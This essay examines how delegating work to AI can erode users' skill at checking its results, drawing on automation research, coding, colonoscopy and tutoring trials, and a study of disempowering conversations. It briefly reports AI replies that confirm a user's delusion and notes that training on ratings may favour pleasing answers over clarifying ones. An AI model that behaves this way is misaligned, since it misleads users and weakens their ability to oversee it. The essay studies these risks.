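Nearly every safeguard for delegated work depends on a person who can say what she wants, recognise a bad result and step in. People may lose some of that ability if they hand over the work for long enough. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Designers automated plants partly because they considered operators unreliable, yet they left operators to watch for faults and take over when the automatic controls failed. Bainbridge pointed out that these jobs can demand more skill than the routine work the machines now did. When a plant fails in a way its designers didn't foresee, the operator has to diagnose an unusual problem quickly, with little recent practice controlling the plant. Watching is also hard, because even motivated people can't pay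 close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

Most plant operators in 1983 had learned by running plants by hand. Bainbridge warned that their successors would lack those skills, so a plant could run safely for years on expertise that nobody was replacing. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes skilled.

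### Why weaker checking is hard to notice

Delegation can lead to more delegation. A person who delegates work practises it less, so she gets worse at checking it, and worse checking makes delegation look like a better idea than it is.

Suppose the materials scientist delegates all her literature searches. As in the earlier test, each takes 15 minutes to request and check, and one result in ten contains an error. She needs 20 minutes to repair an error she catches, but an error she misses wastes 2,000 minutes of testing.

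| Share of errors she catches | Errors she sees in 100 results | Cost she notices per search | True cost per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 16.6 minutes | 56.6 minutes |
| 50% | 5 | 16.0 minutes | 116.0 minutes |
| 20% | 2 | 15.4 minutes | 175.4 minutes |

As the user's checking gets worse, she catches fewer errors, so the system seems to improve. The time she notices spending falls slightly, while the true total triples because of the errors she missed. Those errors may surface weeks later as a failed test with several possible causes. She also gets slower at doing searches herself, which makes delegation look even better.

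A system that had really improved would give her the same impression. To tell the difference, she could ask a colleague to slip known errors into some results and count how many she finds. Airports test their security staff similarly by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

The loop is not inevitable. In coding sessions, people who knew the subject handed over more work per instruction and succeeded more often, so heavy delegation can be a sign of skill. But they may lose that skill by delegating, or the people who come after them may never acquire it.

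### Learning a new library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when they do unfamiliar work with AI. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write all the code on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

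In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI scored on average 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than those who did not. Shen and Tamkin report this difference as 17 per cent, although 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The groups differed most in debugging, which anyone supervising AI-written code needs to be able to do. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to resolve them, while the typical AI user had run into one.

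Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
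| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the last row delegated almost as much as those in the first, but they spent a few more minutes finding out what the code did. That would be a quick remedy if it worked, but two people are far too few to show that it does. The programmers also chose how to work, so those who learn quickly may have preferred to ask questions.

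The trial is good evidence that having an assistant reduced what people learned in that hour. It doesn't show whether they would have caught up over months on a real project. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require less participation from the user than a chat window does. They did the work at Anthropic, which sells such agents and would presumably have benefited commercially from a different result.

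### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

The programmers had no skill with Trio to lose. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from experienced doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect polyps. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

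*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. Given the sample size, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

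Missed adenomas matter to patients, so adenoma detection is a more meaningful measure than a quiz. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and differences in patients or season might explain some of the fall in detection. It also can't show whether doctors became worse at recognising adenomas or searched less carefully because they had got used to an alert. A reminder could restore careful searching within days, but doctors who had become worse at recognising adenomas would need retraining.

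The review found no other direct study of whether clinicians' skills decline after exposure to AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, from Norway, also describes the evidence as scarce. It adds that recent studies of everyday practice cast doubt on whether AI improves detection in colonoscopy as much as the early trials suggested.

### Taking the AI away

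The difference between trying less and being less able also matters in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, some people solved problems with a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers reduced their pay.

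| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the skipping in the second experiment. Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The rule helped remove 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the AI group, so weaker solvers probably stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested people beforehand to fix this, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6.

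These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. Some of the gap probably reflects missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through a dozen problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake. The extra skipping looks more like unwillingness. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just received answers in seconds come to feel that unaided work takes too long, which makes them more likely to offload the next task. This would be one step in the loop, but the experiments did not test it. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

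Liu and colleagues could only ask people not to use other AI. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. If something similar happened in Liu and colleagues' study, it could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The evidence of lasting loss is more limited. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework later remembered less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI use, but doesn't establish that AI caused the change. None of these studies follows the same people from delegation to weaker checking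 to more delegation, so none observes the whole loop.

### Handing over beliefs, values and decisions

People can also hand over judgements that have little to do with technical skill. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper calls a person disempowered if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A single conversation seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

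A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the AI may distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
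| Value judgements | A user says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Actions | A user leaves many decisions, in many parts of life, to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |

These percentages are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations. The rates are also rough. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could achieve that while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones.

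Sharma and colleagues found that 0.048 per cent of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018 per cent showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives, then regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

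Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The lower figure offers the materials scientist only limited reassurance, because the ratings cover moral and personal choices. If she let the system decide what counts as a good explanation for her plates, the ratings might well not reflect it.

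### When people approve of help that weakens them

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that users rated those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were below average where people had apparently acted against their values, presumably because some of them regretted it, but above average where people had apparently adopted false beliefs. People who have accepted a false belief have no reason to complain about it, so their ratings can't be used to detect the harm.

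Many developers train models partly on users' ratings of replies, which can make the models less likely to ask clarifying questions. If a busy scientist asks for the average lifetime of her plates, she may prefer a reply that gives a correct number at once to one that asks about the plates that never failed. The question might have taught her to spot a wrong average next time, but her rating doesn't measure that benefit.

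In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They apply Bainbridge's irony to AI, arguing that people need expertise to direct and review the system's work, but relying on the system can weaken that expertise. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.

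Denton and colleagues want developers to judge models by their effects over whole conversations, months and years, as well as by single replies. Researchers already follow people with diaries and repeated surveys, but the results usually arrive after a model is finished. They propose turning this kind of evidence into training data, objectives and tests for models. Training would then balance immediate usefulness against later effects, rather than sacrificing usefulness for the sake of those effects.

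It is difficult to trace a decline in a person's skills to one model's behaviour, because skills change for many reasons. By the time anyone has measured the decline, developers will have replaced the model. Long-term measures can also be poor proxies for whether a product benefits its users. Companies that recommend videos or posts moved from counting clicks to measuring whether people kept coming back, but people also come back to things they are addicted to.

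There is also a risk of paternalism. A scientist with a deadline may want the number without a lesson, and she may be right. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what is good for them, and ask developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing and which values they are using. Letting the user choose would avoid part of the problem. ChatGPT and Claude Code already have learning modes, though the people who most need one may be the least likely to turn it on.

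*Alignment Myopia* is a position paper and tests none of its proposals. The direct evidence about training is also milder than the ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used a preference model, which predicts what people will like, to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the preference model didn't discourage such replies or strongly favour them.

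### Skills people can afford to lose

People have lost many skills to tools and been better off. Few adults now do long division by hand, and a researcher who doesn't have to can spend the time on harder questions. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask when supposed laziness is really a sensible reallocation of effort. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues don't count someone who uses GPS and can no longer steer by the stars as disempowered, because she still knows where she is and can go where she wants.

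Relying on an AI system is less like relying on a calculator than it seems, because a rough estimate will expose most calculator mistakes but may not reveal that an AI system has chosen the wrong thing to calculate. Relying on GPS also has risks. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt the satellites.

Liu and colleagues object that some skills which seem easy to hand over are needed to learn others. A pupil who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do fractions for her. An adult who already knows algebra can more safely forget fractions, so delegating the same work may harm a student much more than her teacher.

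For control, the important question is whether losing a skill would stop the user from noticing a bad result or saying what she wanted instead. Shen and Tamkin drew a similar line when they designed their quiz. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but left out writing code, because anyone can correct a syntax error with a quick search. The scientist might sort her own skills like this:

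| Skill | Can she let it go? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up failure times by hand | Yes | Software does this reliably, and large mistakes are easy to see |
| Remembering the commands in her statistics program | Probably | She can look them up, and a wrong command often produces an error message |
| Knowing that plates which never failed affect the average | No | The wrong average looks just as valid as the right one |
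| Recognising unusual corrosion on a plate | No | This gives her evidence that doesn't come from the system |
| Deciding what would count as a good explanation | No | Without this she can't direct the search |

Not everyone in her laboratory needs all of these skills. She could rely on a colleague who knows the statistics, as long as he still practises and she asks him. If everyone assumes that somebody else has kept the skill, they may not find out that nobody has until they need it.

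### What helps people keep their skills

The clearest tests of remedies come from teaching. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students with no AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. Another group used a tutor designed to support learning, which partly reduced the harm, according to Liu and colleagues. Good design can therefore help, but the students in this group did not clearly end up better at mathematics than those with no AI.

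Hints also look promising in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. People who said they had used the AI mainly for direct answers later solved 65 per cent of problems without it, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for those who never had AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who were offered it but didn't use it solved 89 per cent. They did much better than the people who never had AI, which suggests that those who avoided direct answers were different to begin with. However, all four groups had similar scores on the easy problems beforehand.

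When the person does the work and the AI gives feedback, the person's skills may improve rather than just decline less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also reports a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, a large effect. The result may not carry over to a task as different as checking a scientific explanation, though, and this kind of feedback requires an AI that can judge the work well.

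None of these trials tested the common advice to attempt a task before asking AI. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics teaching without AI, where Manu Kapur (2014) found that students who tried to solve problems before being taught the method understood it better than students who were taught first. Tankelevitch and colleagues add that, in creative work, an AI introduced too early can fix people's attention on its ideas. For learning, both findings favour a real attempt over a token one, but a real attempt takes time the scientist hoped to save.

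Liu and colleagues doubt that remedies that depend on the user will be enough, because users are always tempted to offload work. A fixed schedule for working unaided removes some of the temptation. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if they couldn't. The scientist could do one literature search in ten herself. With the numbers above, this would add about 45 minutes of visible work to every ten searches. If it kept her catching 80 per cent of errors instead of 50, it would save her nearly an hour on each of the other nine. Nobody has measured whether one in ten is often enough.
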